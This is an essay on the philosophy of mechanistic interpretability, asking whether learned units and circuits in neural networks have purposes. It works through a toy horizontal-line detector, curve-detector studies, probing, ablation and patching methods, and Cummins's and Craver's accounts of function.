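# Whether the parts of a trained neural network have purposes, though nobody designed them

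## A line detector that nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another, such as the brightness values of a photograph into a probability for each of a thousand labels. It consists of many small calculating elements, and a training procedure, not a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained networks to find out how they arrive at their results, and they routinely assign jobs to the pieces they find. They report that one piece detects curves, another detects dog heads, and a group of pieces copies names. Engineers talk about the parts of a pump in a similar way, but no engineer planned the parts of these networks, and it is disputed what kind of fact such a job is, or whether it is a fact about the part at all.

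### What engineers choose and what they leave to training

Engineers mainly choose the architecture, the data and the loss. The architecture is the number of calculating elements and which elements feed into which. The data might be a million labelled photographs. The loss is a number that measures the network's error. In a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

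Each calculating element is called a unit, or artificial neuron. As Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function. This function often leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer of units takes its inputs from earlier layers. In a convolutional network, like the one they built for photographs, a unit applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears.

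Nobody chooses the network's weights. They start as random numbers, and a training procedure called gradient descent adjusts them using small batches of data. For each batch, it calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then nudges the weight in that direction. After many rounds, the network labels photographs well. Nobody decides at any point that a certain unit should detect lines. The loss depends only on the network's final answers and has no term for lines, curves or ears.

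This division of labour explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write, "No human wrote the blueprint"; on their account, people grow networks rather than build them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, contrast nervous systems that evolved over millions of years with networks "designed by human engineers". Engineers designed the architecture but not the weights, and the dispute about purposes concerns the weights. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah making the same distinction. He says the weights are something like a compiled computer program, and the architecture is the odd machine that runs it.

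Researchers look for functions in single units, the simplest case, and in larger pieces of several sizes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as the basic pieces. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, or a weighted combination of the layer's units, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. Features and the weights between them form circuits, which carry out a step or a task. One circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads that face left and one for dog heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way.

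"Part" can't mean only a unit, because many units have no single job that anyone can state. The same network contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, a technique that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some units that had made no sense individually turned out to contribute to features that did, including more curve detectors. The difficulty also arises outside image networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists neurons, individual weights and attention heads (the components of language models that move information from one word's position to another's) as obvious structural pieces that often don't match functional roles. "Part" will therefore mean any piece of a network to which someone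 assigns a function, whether a unit, a feature, an attention head or a circuit.

### Nine weights

A very small unit is enough to raise the problem. Its input is a black-and-white image of three pixels by three, where a lit pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. Suppose that training has left it with these weights:

```
-1  -1  -1
 2   2   2
-1  -1  -1
```

To get the unit's total, add up the weights that lie under lit pixels.

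| Lit pixels | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Middle row | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Middle column | −1 + 2 − 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | −1 + 2 − 1 | 0 |
| All nine | −3 + 6 − 3 | 0 |
| Centre pixel only | 2 | 2 |
| Top and middle rows | −3 + 6 | 3 |
| Top row | −3 | −3 |

The first four rows of the table show why someone would call this unit a horizontal-line detector. A horizontal line through the middle gives 6. A vertical or slanting line lights one pixel in each row, so the gain in the middle cancels the losses above and below. Lighting the whole image cancels out too, so the unit doesn't merely respond to brightness. Of the 512 possible black-and-white images on a 3×3 grid, only the lit middle row reaches 6, and none goes higher. The unit responds much more strongly to one kind of input than to others, which researchers call selectivity.

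The lower rows of the table show that the unit also responds to patterns other than horizontal lines. A single dot gives 2, and the edge of a bright area gives 3. If *t*, *m* and *b* are the numbers of lit pixels in the top, middle and bottom rows, the total is 2*m* − *t* − *b*, or (*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *b*). The unit computes how much brighter the middle row is than its two neighbours. In an image with shades of grey, a line at a third of full brightness would give 2, the same as a single dot at full brightness. "Horizontal-line detector" thus describes the pattern that produces the unit's strongest response. The name is reasonable, but it isn't in the formula, and somebody who knew all nine weights but had never thought about pictures might not come up with it.

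### The same pattern in cats and in networks

Physiologists found this pattern in living brains long before anyone trained a network on photographs. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, at Johns Hopkins, began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them small spots of light and black dots. The cells hardly responded. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes how one cell barely responded for three or four hours, then fired "like a machine gun" as they were sliding a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the cat's retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations. Hubel and Wiesel took months to convince themselves that it was not an optical artefact.

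*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel's first full report, is based on forty-five cells, each of which they observed for two to nine hours. One cell behaved very much like the 3×3 unit with its nine weights given a quarter turn. A small spot of light in the centre of the cell's field produced a weak response, a large spot over the whole field produced none, a narrow vertical slit produced a strong response, and a horizontal slit produced none. The turned unit's totals for these patterns are 2, 0, 6 and 0. Hubel and Wiesel explained the cell in the same way, by addition and cancelling. Light on a central strip excited it and light on the flanks inhibited it. The vertical slit covered the strip and missed the flanks, while the horizontal one covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks. The cancelling was so exact that Hubel later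 compared it to an acid-base titration. Some cells in the study, however, responded only to movement, which a unit that takes in one still image cannot reproduce.

Engineers describe such cells with Gabor functions, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out from the centre. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses them for this purpose, and the nine weights are about the simplest version possible, with one bright stripe between two dark ones. Training produces the same patterns without anyone specifying them. In the first layer of AlexNet, the network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the learned weights form blobs, edges and bars in various orientations, as the comparison in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) shows. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that networks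 trained on images all tend to learn Gabor-like filters or colour blobs in the first layer, and that this seems to happen whatever the exact loss or collection of natural images. Line detectors are therefore not peculiar to one training run, but this regularity makes their purpose harder to state. If much the same filter appears under different losses, it is not obvious that its purpose is to serve the particular task that any one team set.

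### Three things that "function" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "function" has more than one meaning. In mathematics, a function is a mapping that gives one output for each input. The line unit's function in this sense is the rule 2*m* − *t* − *b*, and a whole network has one too. Nobody disputes functions of this kind, but they do little to settle whether a network's parts have purposes, because a unit with random weights also has one. Knowing a whole network's mapping isn't enough to understand the network, either. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out a language model as a single enormous formula and still have no explanation of its behaviour in any specific situation. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the strange thing about the field is that researchers can inspect every weight as precisely as they like and still not know how the network does what it does.

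A function can also be what a part does within a larger system, and this is what interpretability researchers usually mean by the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the aim of the field as describing "the function of different network components", on the idea that different parts of a network learn different steps of an algorithm. Some researchers begin with a part and look for its role, while others begin with a role and look for a part that fills it. The claim that the nine weights detect horizontal lines is of this kind. It goes beyond the formula because it picks out one aspect of the unit's behaviour as the one that matters to the rest of the network. The claim has some basis if later units use the total to find the edges of tables. If no later unit takes input from this one, the unit contributes nothing, even though its formula is the same. Researchers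 can test by experiment which is the case.

A function can also be what a part is for. A stone that has rolled against an open door keeps it open, but that is only what the stone does. A rubber doorstop is for keeping doors open, even while it lies in a drawer. If the doorstop slips, it has failed, whereas a stone that slips has only moved. Unlike a claim about what a thing does, a claim about what it is for usually suggests why the thing is there and sets a standard it can fall short of.

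Writers often slip from saying what a part does to saying what it is for, and often this does no harm. When Hubel says of the shadow of the glass slide, "That was what the cell wanted", no reader supposes that the cell had wishes. Olah and colleagues ask why units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other are "useful to the network", and suggest that they help to find the boundaries of objects. They go further in discussing InceptionV1, where one layer has a unit that responds only to cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly respond to dogs. This arrangement suggests to them that such mixed units are "in some sense, deliberate", since mixing lets the network use fewer units. It is unclear what that sense is, since nobody deliberated over the arrangement.

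In *Brain Mechanisms of Vision* (1979), Hubel and Wiesel introduce the cerebral cortex as "a kind of invention by evolution", and many biologists and philosophers would say that natural selection can give a brain cell a purpose without any inventor. A trained network is instead the product of a training run, and researchers know less about that run than about the network it produces. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and how and why those mechanisms form remains largely open.

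Examining the part itself doesn't settle the question either, because engineers can make the same part on purpose. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* replaces learned weights with ready-made Gabor filters at evenly spaced angles. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, engineers prescribe the general form of the filters and leave the details to training. The resulting networks classify images about as accurately as ordinary ones, and sometimes more accurately. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a set of curve detectors whose weights the researchers wrote by hand after studying the learned ones in InceptionV1. The handmade detectors respond approximately as the learned ones do over a range of radii and orientations.

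Suppose two identical networks each contain the line unit, with the same nine weights. In one network, an engineer set the unit's weights by hand because she wanted to detect horizontal lines. In the other, gradient descent produced them. The two units compute the same mapping and have the same effect on later units. Hardly anyone would deny that the hand-set unit is for detecting horizontal lines. Can the learned unit also be for detecting them, although nobody planned it?

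There are three main accounts of what gives a part a purpose. On the contribution account, a part is for whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole network, regardless of its history, so the two copies have the same purpose. On the selection account, a part is for the effect that explains why a selection process kept it. The learned unit then has a purpose only if gradient descent is such a process and kept the unit for its response to lines. On the intention account, a part is for what a designer or user means it to do. The typed unit then has a purpose of its own, while the learned one at most shares in the purpose the engineers had for the whole network.

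## How researchers work out what a part does

On each of these accounts, somebody first has to find out what the part does. For the line unit, this takes a few minutes of arithmetic. But a unit in a real network may be many layers deep, where its inputs are the outputs of other units, and nobody could list all the images that might reach it. Researchers have several methods for such cases, some of which support much stronger claims than others.

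*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020) applies most of these methods to ten units in InceptionV1. The researchers expected to understand the units in a week but spent months on them. The network was already about five years old at the time, and most research has since moved to language models. The study is still a good case to follow from start to finish because the same few units went through so many tests.

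### What makes a unit fire

The claim that the ten units detect curves could mean several things, and Cammarata and colleagues defend four of them. They argue that curves themselves make the units fire (give an output above zero), rather than something that tends to occur with curves, and that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They also argue that the units have no other function, and that together they cover all orientations.

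The easiest test is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that produce a unit's highest outputs. For unit 379 in layer 3b, the one Cammarata and colleagues examined most closely, many of these images show clocks, so someone who saw only the images could take it for a clock detector.

To rule this out, they broke the unit's total down into its terms, a method called attribution. Each term is the output of one earlier unit multiplied by the weight that connects it to unit 379, so the largest terms show which earlier units contributed most to the response. For the line unit, an image with its top and middle rows lit gives a total of 3, made up of 6 from the middle row and −3 from the top. For the clocks, the attributions pointed to the curves in the pictures.

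Researchers can also construct an input instead of searching for one. In feature visualisation, they start with an arbitrary image, calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the unit's total, change each pixel slightly in that direction, and repeat. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For the line unit, brightening a pixel changes the total by exactly the weight over that pixel, so the middle row brightens and the other six pixels darken until only the middle row is lit. For the curve units, the procedure always produced curves, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety among the images. Olah and colleagues count this as evidence of a causal link, since everything in the final image is there because it made the unit fire more.

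Both tests concern unit 379's strongest responses, which are rare. The unit fires in about 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, so a second job could go unnoticed among the weak responses. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand, drawn from all levels of the unit's activity, without seeing how active each image had made it. He labelled them as matching curves (in the unit's orientation), imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) or unrelated images. The labels fitted the activity well. Matching curves made the unit fire strongly, imperfect ones made it fire weakly, and opposing curves pushed its total furthest below zero.

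The result is less clear-cut when all of the unit's firing is counted. Clear curves are rare in photographs, and weak firing is so much more common than strong firing that the strong cases are invisible on a plot of how often each level occurs. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level of activity by its size as well as its frequency, because a large output affects later units more than a small one. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. The team attributes the rest to noise and labelling mistakes. Some images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated did contain faint curves, which he noticed only after seeing the attributions, and the researchers suggest that in such cases the unit detects curves better than a human observer. That may be right, but if every apparent error were explained this way, no one could catch the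 unit responding to the wrong thing.

Drawn stimuli avoid the labelling problem, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in the picture. The method comes from neurophysiology. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes an earlier use, in which experimenters showed units of an image network the same 362 shapes that physiologists had shown to single brain cells. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of every orientation and many radii. The best curve raised unit 379's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average over photographs. They then drew corners from two straight lines and rounded them step by step, and the peak response rose with each step towards an arc. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since changes a person can barely see sometimes moved the activity by several standard deviations.

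To test the claim about orientations, the team rotated photographs that made one unit fire. As that unit's activity fell, the activity of the next unit in the family rose. The ten units leave some gaps between the orientations they cover, which other units that respond to two orientations partly fill. Gorton later recovered more curve detectors with sparse autoencoders, so a family of single units may not include every curve detector in a network.

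Even with good data on what makes a unit fire, researchers have to choose how to describe it. Unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they concede that this is a judgement call.

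### Training a probe

A layer can carry information that no single unit responds to strongly. To look for it, researchers train a small classifier called a probe. The probe takes the layer's activity as input and learns to predict a property the researchers have labelled, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum, as a unit does, and predicts that the property is present if the total passes a threshold. Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer.

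The 3×3 images show how little a probe's success can mean. Suppose someone trains a probe on the nine raw pixel values to pick out the image in which only the middle row is lit. The line unit's own nine weights, with a threshold of 5.5, would do this perfectly, because every other image totals 5 or less. Training could well find those weights. The probe would then be an excellent line detector with no network involved, because the information is in the pixels and the probe extracts it.

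Trained networks carry the same risk. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that show this. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. The 2026 paper also reports that in people, the category of a seen object can be decoded from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Researchers can use a successful probe to decide where to look, but to find out whether the network uses the information, they have to change it and observe the effect later in the network.

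### Reading the weights and writing them again

The line unit's weights are easy to read because each one applies to a pixel. In deeper layers, each weight connects two units, and researchers can learn little from it until they know what the earlier unit responds to. Any mistake in their description of the earlier unit can therefore lead to a mistake about the later one.

The main inputs to the curve detectors are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights that connects a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero, so the full detector's total rises when simple detectors are active at successive points along a matching curve. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same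 arc, which explains why opposing curves lower the total. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation.

This shows how the response comes about, which no collection of images could do. It also gives some evidence against a second job, because no other strong group of weights feeds the unit. That evidence is incomplete, since Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. The grids are also a simplification. In this network, two sets of weights with a nonlinear step between them connect the layers, and the researchers multiplied the two together as if that step were absent.

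A more demanding test is to rebuild the part by hand, as *Curve Circuits* did with curve detectors. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network, and that the circuit has around 50,000 weights. The design can still be described briefly. Gabor filters feed detectors of rough line segments, which feed detectors of lines and simple curves, which in turn feed the full curve detectors. At each stage, positive weights follow the outline of the shape. Many units are rotated copies of one another, which Shah estimates reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

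Shah also notes that the handmade circuit, unlike the learned one, does not handle varied colours and textures. The researchers understood the geometry well enough to reproduce it, but the learned weights do more than that. The handmade circuit's success shows that such a mechanism is enough to produce the responses, but the claim that the learned units work this way rests on reading their actual weights.

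### Removing a part or replacing its activity

In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a part and measure how the network's behaviour changes. The simplest form sets the part's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the method in language models to Michel and colleagues (2019). They tested the 144 attention heads of a model called BERT by removing them, and found that most contributed very little to performance. The heads that concentrated most strongly on particular words were not necessarily the important ones.

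Zero may be an unusual value for the part, and it may disrupt later units for that reason alone. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. If all 512 black-and-white images are equally common, and negative totals become zero, the line unit's average output is 432/512, or about 0.84. Zero ablation feeds 0 to the later units on every image, and mean ablation feeds them 0.84. Both methods remove this unit's information about whether a line is present, but zero ablation also removes the average input that later units normally receive from it.

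Researchers use activation patching to make a more specific comparison. They run the network on one input, record the part's activity, and insert that activity while the network processes another input. Suppose a small network labels 3×3 images as "horizontal" or "vertical" and contains the line unit, which outputs 6 for a horizontal line and 0 for a vertical one. The researchers show the network the vertical line but replace the unit's 0 with 6. If the label switches to "horizontal", the difference in this unit's output is enough to account for the different labels. If the label stays the same, the network may be relying on other units.

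Unlike probes or the images that activate a part most strongly, these experiments provide causal evidence, but their results depend on how researchers set them up. Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda (2024), who found that the outcome of patching can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and measures success. Kadem and Zheng point out that a small effect may also only mean that another part does the same work, in which case removing either part would change little but removing both would change a lot.

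A large effect can also mislead. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, but it recovers after they permanently destroy the region. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits. The immediate effect doesn't show that the region itself produces the song.

### Selective units and important units

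The images that most strongly activate a unit are much easier to collect than ablation results, but a unit's selectivity is often a poor guide to its importance for the task. Hu and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues (2018), *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, as evidence for this. A highly selective unit may matter little because its importance depends on what the rest of the network does with its output. Information can also be spread across units that are not very selective individually. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found that features of an animal's task could still be decoded from activity in the prefrontal cortex after they excluded every individually selective cell.

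Other experiments do find important selective units. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied networks that were trained without category labels but still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. Removing these units led to distinct recognition deficits. This is compatible with the results of Morcos and colleagues, because selectivity can be a weak predictor of importance across all the units of a network while certain groups of selective units still matter a great deal. Researchers therefore have to test importance case by case.

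Hu and colleagues also cite Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, on the same point, though it offers a different kind of evidence. Dipani and Ratan Murty showed 36 trained networks image sets that neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene regions in the brain. Every network had units that responded significantly more to one category than to every other. The researchers then compared the units' responses to 515 natural photographs with brain scans of people who had seen the same photographs. In the face region, one person's average response pattern correlated with another's at about 0.98. The correlation for the best network's face units was 0.32 below the human level.

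Dipani and Ratan Murty explain this by pointing out that the label "face-selective" covers both units that respond only to faces and units that respond to nearly everything but slightly more to faces. They also tried to predict the brain responses without the selective units, and then with the selective units alone. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. However, a unit that doesn't help predict brain responses might still be essential to the network's own task. The study supports Hu and colleagues' warning about reading too much into selectivity, but it did not measure the same thing as Morcos and colleagues.

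### Following the output

To find out what a part contributes, researchers also have to trace where its output goes. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors feed units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. Olah and colleagues report that these units use the curve detectors as expected. A circle detector, for example, should take input from detectors for curves of different orientations, each at the matching place around a ring.

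Such tracing is hard in ordinary language models, where almost every unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make it easier by training small language models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

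They then wrote twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it. The procedure gives every component a switch, then adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of components left on. A component that is switched off stays at its average activity whatever the input, as in mean ablation. At equal performance, the resulting circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also found that the model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, but that its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit's few components.

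One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections, and it works in two steps. In an early layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another unit's activity is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. This description covers every step from input to answer. Nobody has such a complete description of the steps between unit 379 and the label on a photograph.

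This description still covers only one task. The two units and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, which uses 9 of them to close strings. Gao and colleagues found that some components kept the same interpretation across the full range of training text and others did not. A "quote detector" may therefore do something else in other tasks.

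Gao and colleagues used another circuit to make a prediction they could test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. They found an attention head that averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head that treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this is how the circuit works, a long list should dilute the average and lead to the wrong answer. The complete model does fail in this way on longer lists. Nobody would have predicted this failure from a loose description such as "this part counts brackets".

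Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them to reach the abilities of the leading systems. A method for linking a sparse model to an ordinary one has given only preliminary results, so we don't yet know how closely the circuits in ordinary models resemble those in sparse ones.

### From presence to role

Hu and colleagues rank claims about a part by how much evidence each one needs. The weakest claim is that the part contains certain information, which researchers can establish with a probe. A stronger claim is that later computations use that information. By ablating or patching the part, researchers can show causal relevance, meaning that changing the part changes the network's behaviour. A claim about causal role is more specific still, because it must specify which operation the part performs, and many accounts of that operation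 may fit the same ablation result.

The line unit illustrates the difference between relevance and role. Suppose that setting its output to zero ruins a network's ability to recognise tables. Later units may use its information about where the horizontal edges are, or they may just depend on a constant input of about 0.84, which any source could supply. Both accounts predict the damage, but mean ablation can distinguish them because it keeps the constant input and removes the information about lines. If the network still recognises tables under mean ablation, the unit was relevant, but not as a line detector. Hu and colleagues recommend, in general, stating the operation, deriving what should change and what should stay the same, and choosing an intervention for which the rival accounts predict different results.

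Knowing the role of each part does not explain how the roles fit together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, cells on both sides of its frontal cortex show preparatory activity. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but not when they silenced both. Each side could evidently restore the other's activity, which studying one side alone would not have revealed.

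By this standard, the case for the curve detectors is incomplete. The weights, the handmade copy and the tests on images show in detail what the detectors compute, and the connections to circle and spiral detectors show where the output goes. But none of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues list involves removing the units and measuring how the labels change. There is better evidence of a causal role for the bracket circuit, although it belongs to a much smaller and stranger network.

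All of this evidence is about the network as it is now, so every test would give the same result for the hand-set line unit and the identical learned one. If a part's purpose depends on its history, we could know everything the part does and still not know its purpose.

Curve detectors respond a little more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. Cammarata and colleagues, who call this effect combing, documented it in several networks but don't clearly favour any one explanation for it. Many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, and the response might also help the network detect fur. Or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector, with no use of its own.

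## Function as a part's contribution to the whole network

On the contribution account, combing has a purpose only if it helps explain something the network can do now, such as recognising fur. Cummins (1975) developed this account in *Functional Analysis* for hearts, kidneys and single-celled animals, decades before researchers looked for circuits in InceptionV1.

### What a function explains

Most philosophers at the time assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins thought this works only for things that somebody put in place deliberately. A sundial has a pointer because someone wanted its shadow to tell the time. But if a stone fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, local people might tell the time by its shadow for centuries, and that use wouldn't explain how the stone got there. Cummins thought a heart's function likewise doesn't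 explain why the heart is there, since nobody installed it. He also denied that natural selection makes this kind of explanation work, which defenders of selected functions dispute.

The heart's pumping explains how the circulatory system carries oxygen, food and waste around the body. Cummins therefore tied functions to the capacities of a larger system. He defined a part's function relative to an analysis of how the system manages to do something. The part has the function of doing F if it can do F in the system and the analysis correctly explains the system's capacity partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

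Cummins analyses a capacity by breaking it down into other capacities, usually simpler ones, and describing how they are organised. In his plainest example, an assembly line can build a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks follow a set order. A worker may be able to do many other things, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain how the product gets made.

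Under this definition, a thing's function doesn't depend on what designers or users intend. If a device can't prevent accidents, preventing accidents isn't its function in this sense, even if its maker built it for that. Function doesn't depend on survival value either. If flying became useless or even harmful to pigeons, Cummins argues, we would still say their wings have the function of enabling flight, because flight would still need explaining.

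The hand-set line unit and its learned copy therefore have the same function. But Cummins assigns functions only to parts of something larger, so a whole network, such as an image classifier, has no function by itself, though it may have one as part of a phone's camera software.

Most claims in interpretability research fit the definition well. For example, Gao and colleagues explain how twelve components close a string with the right quotation mark. They break one capacity of the model down into simpler capacities of its parts, and they don't need to know how training produced those parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* similarly describes the field's goal as explaining a phenomenon by the organised causal interactions of parts.

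Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, objected that Cummins hadn't said enough about what "organised" means, and contrasted the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin rearranges its parts without changing its volume, but swapping the heart and a kidney would stop the circulation. For Craver, a description of a part's role therefore includes where it is among the other parts, when it acts and what it acts on. In a neural network, the connections determine much of this, so the same simple curve detectors connected at random would not form a full curve detector.

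### Two units that sort lines

We can give the line unit a definite role by placing it in a classifier with only two units, H and V, which receive the same 3×3 image. H is the line unit. V has the same nine weights rotated a quarter turn, so it responds to the middle column as H responds to the middle row. The network outputs "horizontal" if H's total is larger than V's, and "vertical" otherwise. We leave negative totals negative to keep the sums simple.

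The table gives the totals for lines at full brightness and for dim lines at a third of that brightness. In the last two columns, researchers hold one unit at 3, its average over the two bright lines, as in a mean ablation.

| Image | H | V | Intact network | V held at 3 | H held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright row | 6 | 0 | horizontal | horizontal | horizontal |
| Bright column | 0 | 6 | vertical | vertical | vertical |
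| Dim row | 2 | 0 | horizontal | vertical (wrong) | horizontal |
| Dim column | 0 | 2 | vertical | vertical | horizontal (wrong) |

The network can sort both bright and dim lines because it compares two totals from the same image instead of checking one total against a fixed threshold. H's function relative to this capacity is to supply the row total, and V's is to supply the column total.

Holding either unit at 3 changes no answers on bright lines, but researchers who tested only bright lines would be wrong to conclude that neither unit does anything. A part can contribute to a capacity that would survive without it. In Cummins's example, a healthy person can lose the left kidney and still clear waste from the blood, but clearing waste is still the left kidney's function. If a part had to be necessary to have a function, he adds, scientists who knew only about the left kidney would have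 been wrong in everything they said about its function.

### The sound of the heart

A common complaint is that this definition counts too many effects as functions. Cummins himself gives an example. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises combine into a sound characteristic of mammals, and the heartbeat explains why that sound throbs. By this definition, throbbing audibly would be a function of the heart, but hardly anyone would say that it is.

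Cummins replies that some analyses are barely worth giving. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity they explain and very different in kind, and when the organisation of the parts contributes a lot to the explanation. The story about noise does badly on all three criteria, because it explains a noise by smaller noises. He admits that the difference between interesting and uninteresting analyses is a matter of degree.

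The same reply works for networks. Every unit in a layer contributes to the layer's total activity, but contributing to that total is hardly a function, because the total is only a sum, like the volume of the gin. The contributions of H and V to sorting lines are better candidates for functions, because the network can compare a row with a column, which neither unit can do.

This rules out trivial capacities but not unwanted ones. Suppose a classifier labels dogs as wolves whenever the picture contains snow, because one of its units responds to snow. Researchers' analysis of the network's capacity to mislabel dogs may be detailed and informative. On Cummins's definition, the snow unit then has the function of helping to mislabel dogs, though the classifier's engineers would call that a fault.

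Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, accepts this kind of result. In his view, any description of a part's function ultimately depends on an observer's decision about what matters in the system. The engineers and the error researchers care about different capacities, so they assign different functions to the same unit. According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, Craver explicitly denies that there are true functions in the world beyond causal relationships.

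That paper also argues that the observer's choice affects more than Craver allows, because people use functions to decide what the parts are. Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past blood that carried waste, so he took the wall inside it for a filter. Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and could identify what its muscles did. The paper concludes that if functions depend on an observer's interests, so does the arrangement of a mechanism into levels of parts within parts.

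Even so, observers can't assign whatever functions they like. Once a researcher has chosen a capacity, whether a part contributes to it is a matter of fact. For example, the small classifier's output for a dim row when V is stuck at 3 doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But the contribution account can't establish what the snow unit is *really* for, independent of any such choice.

### When several explanations fit

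Even after we choose a capacity, several analyses may fit it. For bright lines, the small classifier contains two circuits that can each do the whole job, one consisting of H and the other of V, so a search for the smallest circuit could return either. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that many different circuits can fit the behaviour of one small network. Testing more varied inputs sometimes settles which analysis is right, as the dim lines do here, but not always, because two procedures may agree on every possible input.

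The classifier provides an example of this as well. H's total is 2*m* − *t* − *b*, where *m*, *t* and *b* now stand for the amounts of light in the middle, top and bottom rows. If *S* is the light in the whole image, then *t* + *b* = *S* − *m*, so H = 3*m* − *S*. In the same way, V = 3*c* − *S*, where *c* is the light in the middle column. Subtracting gives:

H − V = 3(*m* − *c*)

The network therefore outputs "horizontal" exactly when the middle row contains more light than the middle column. A simpler procedure that added up only the light in that row and that column would always give the same answer. So does H measure how much the row stands out from its neighbours, or only how much light the row contains?

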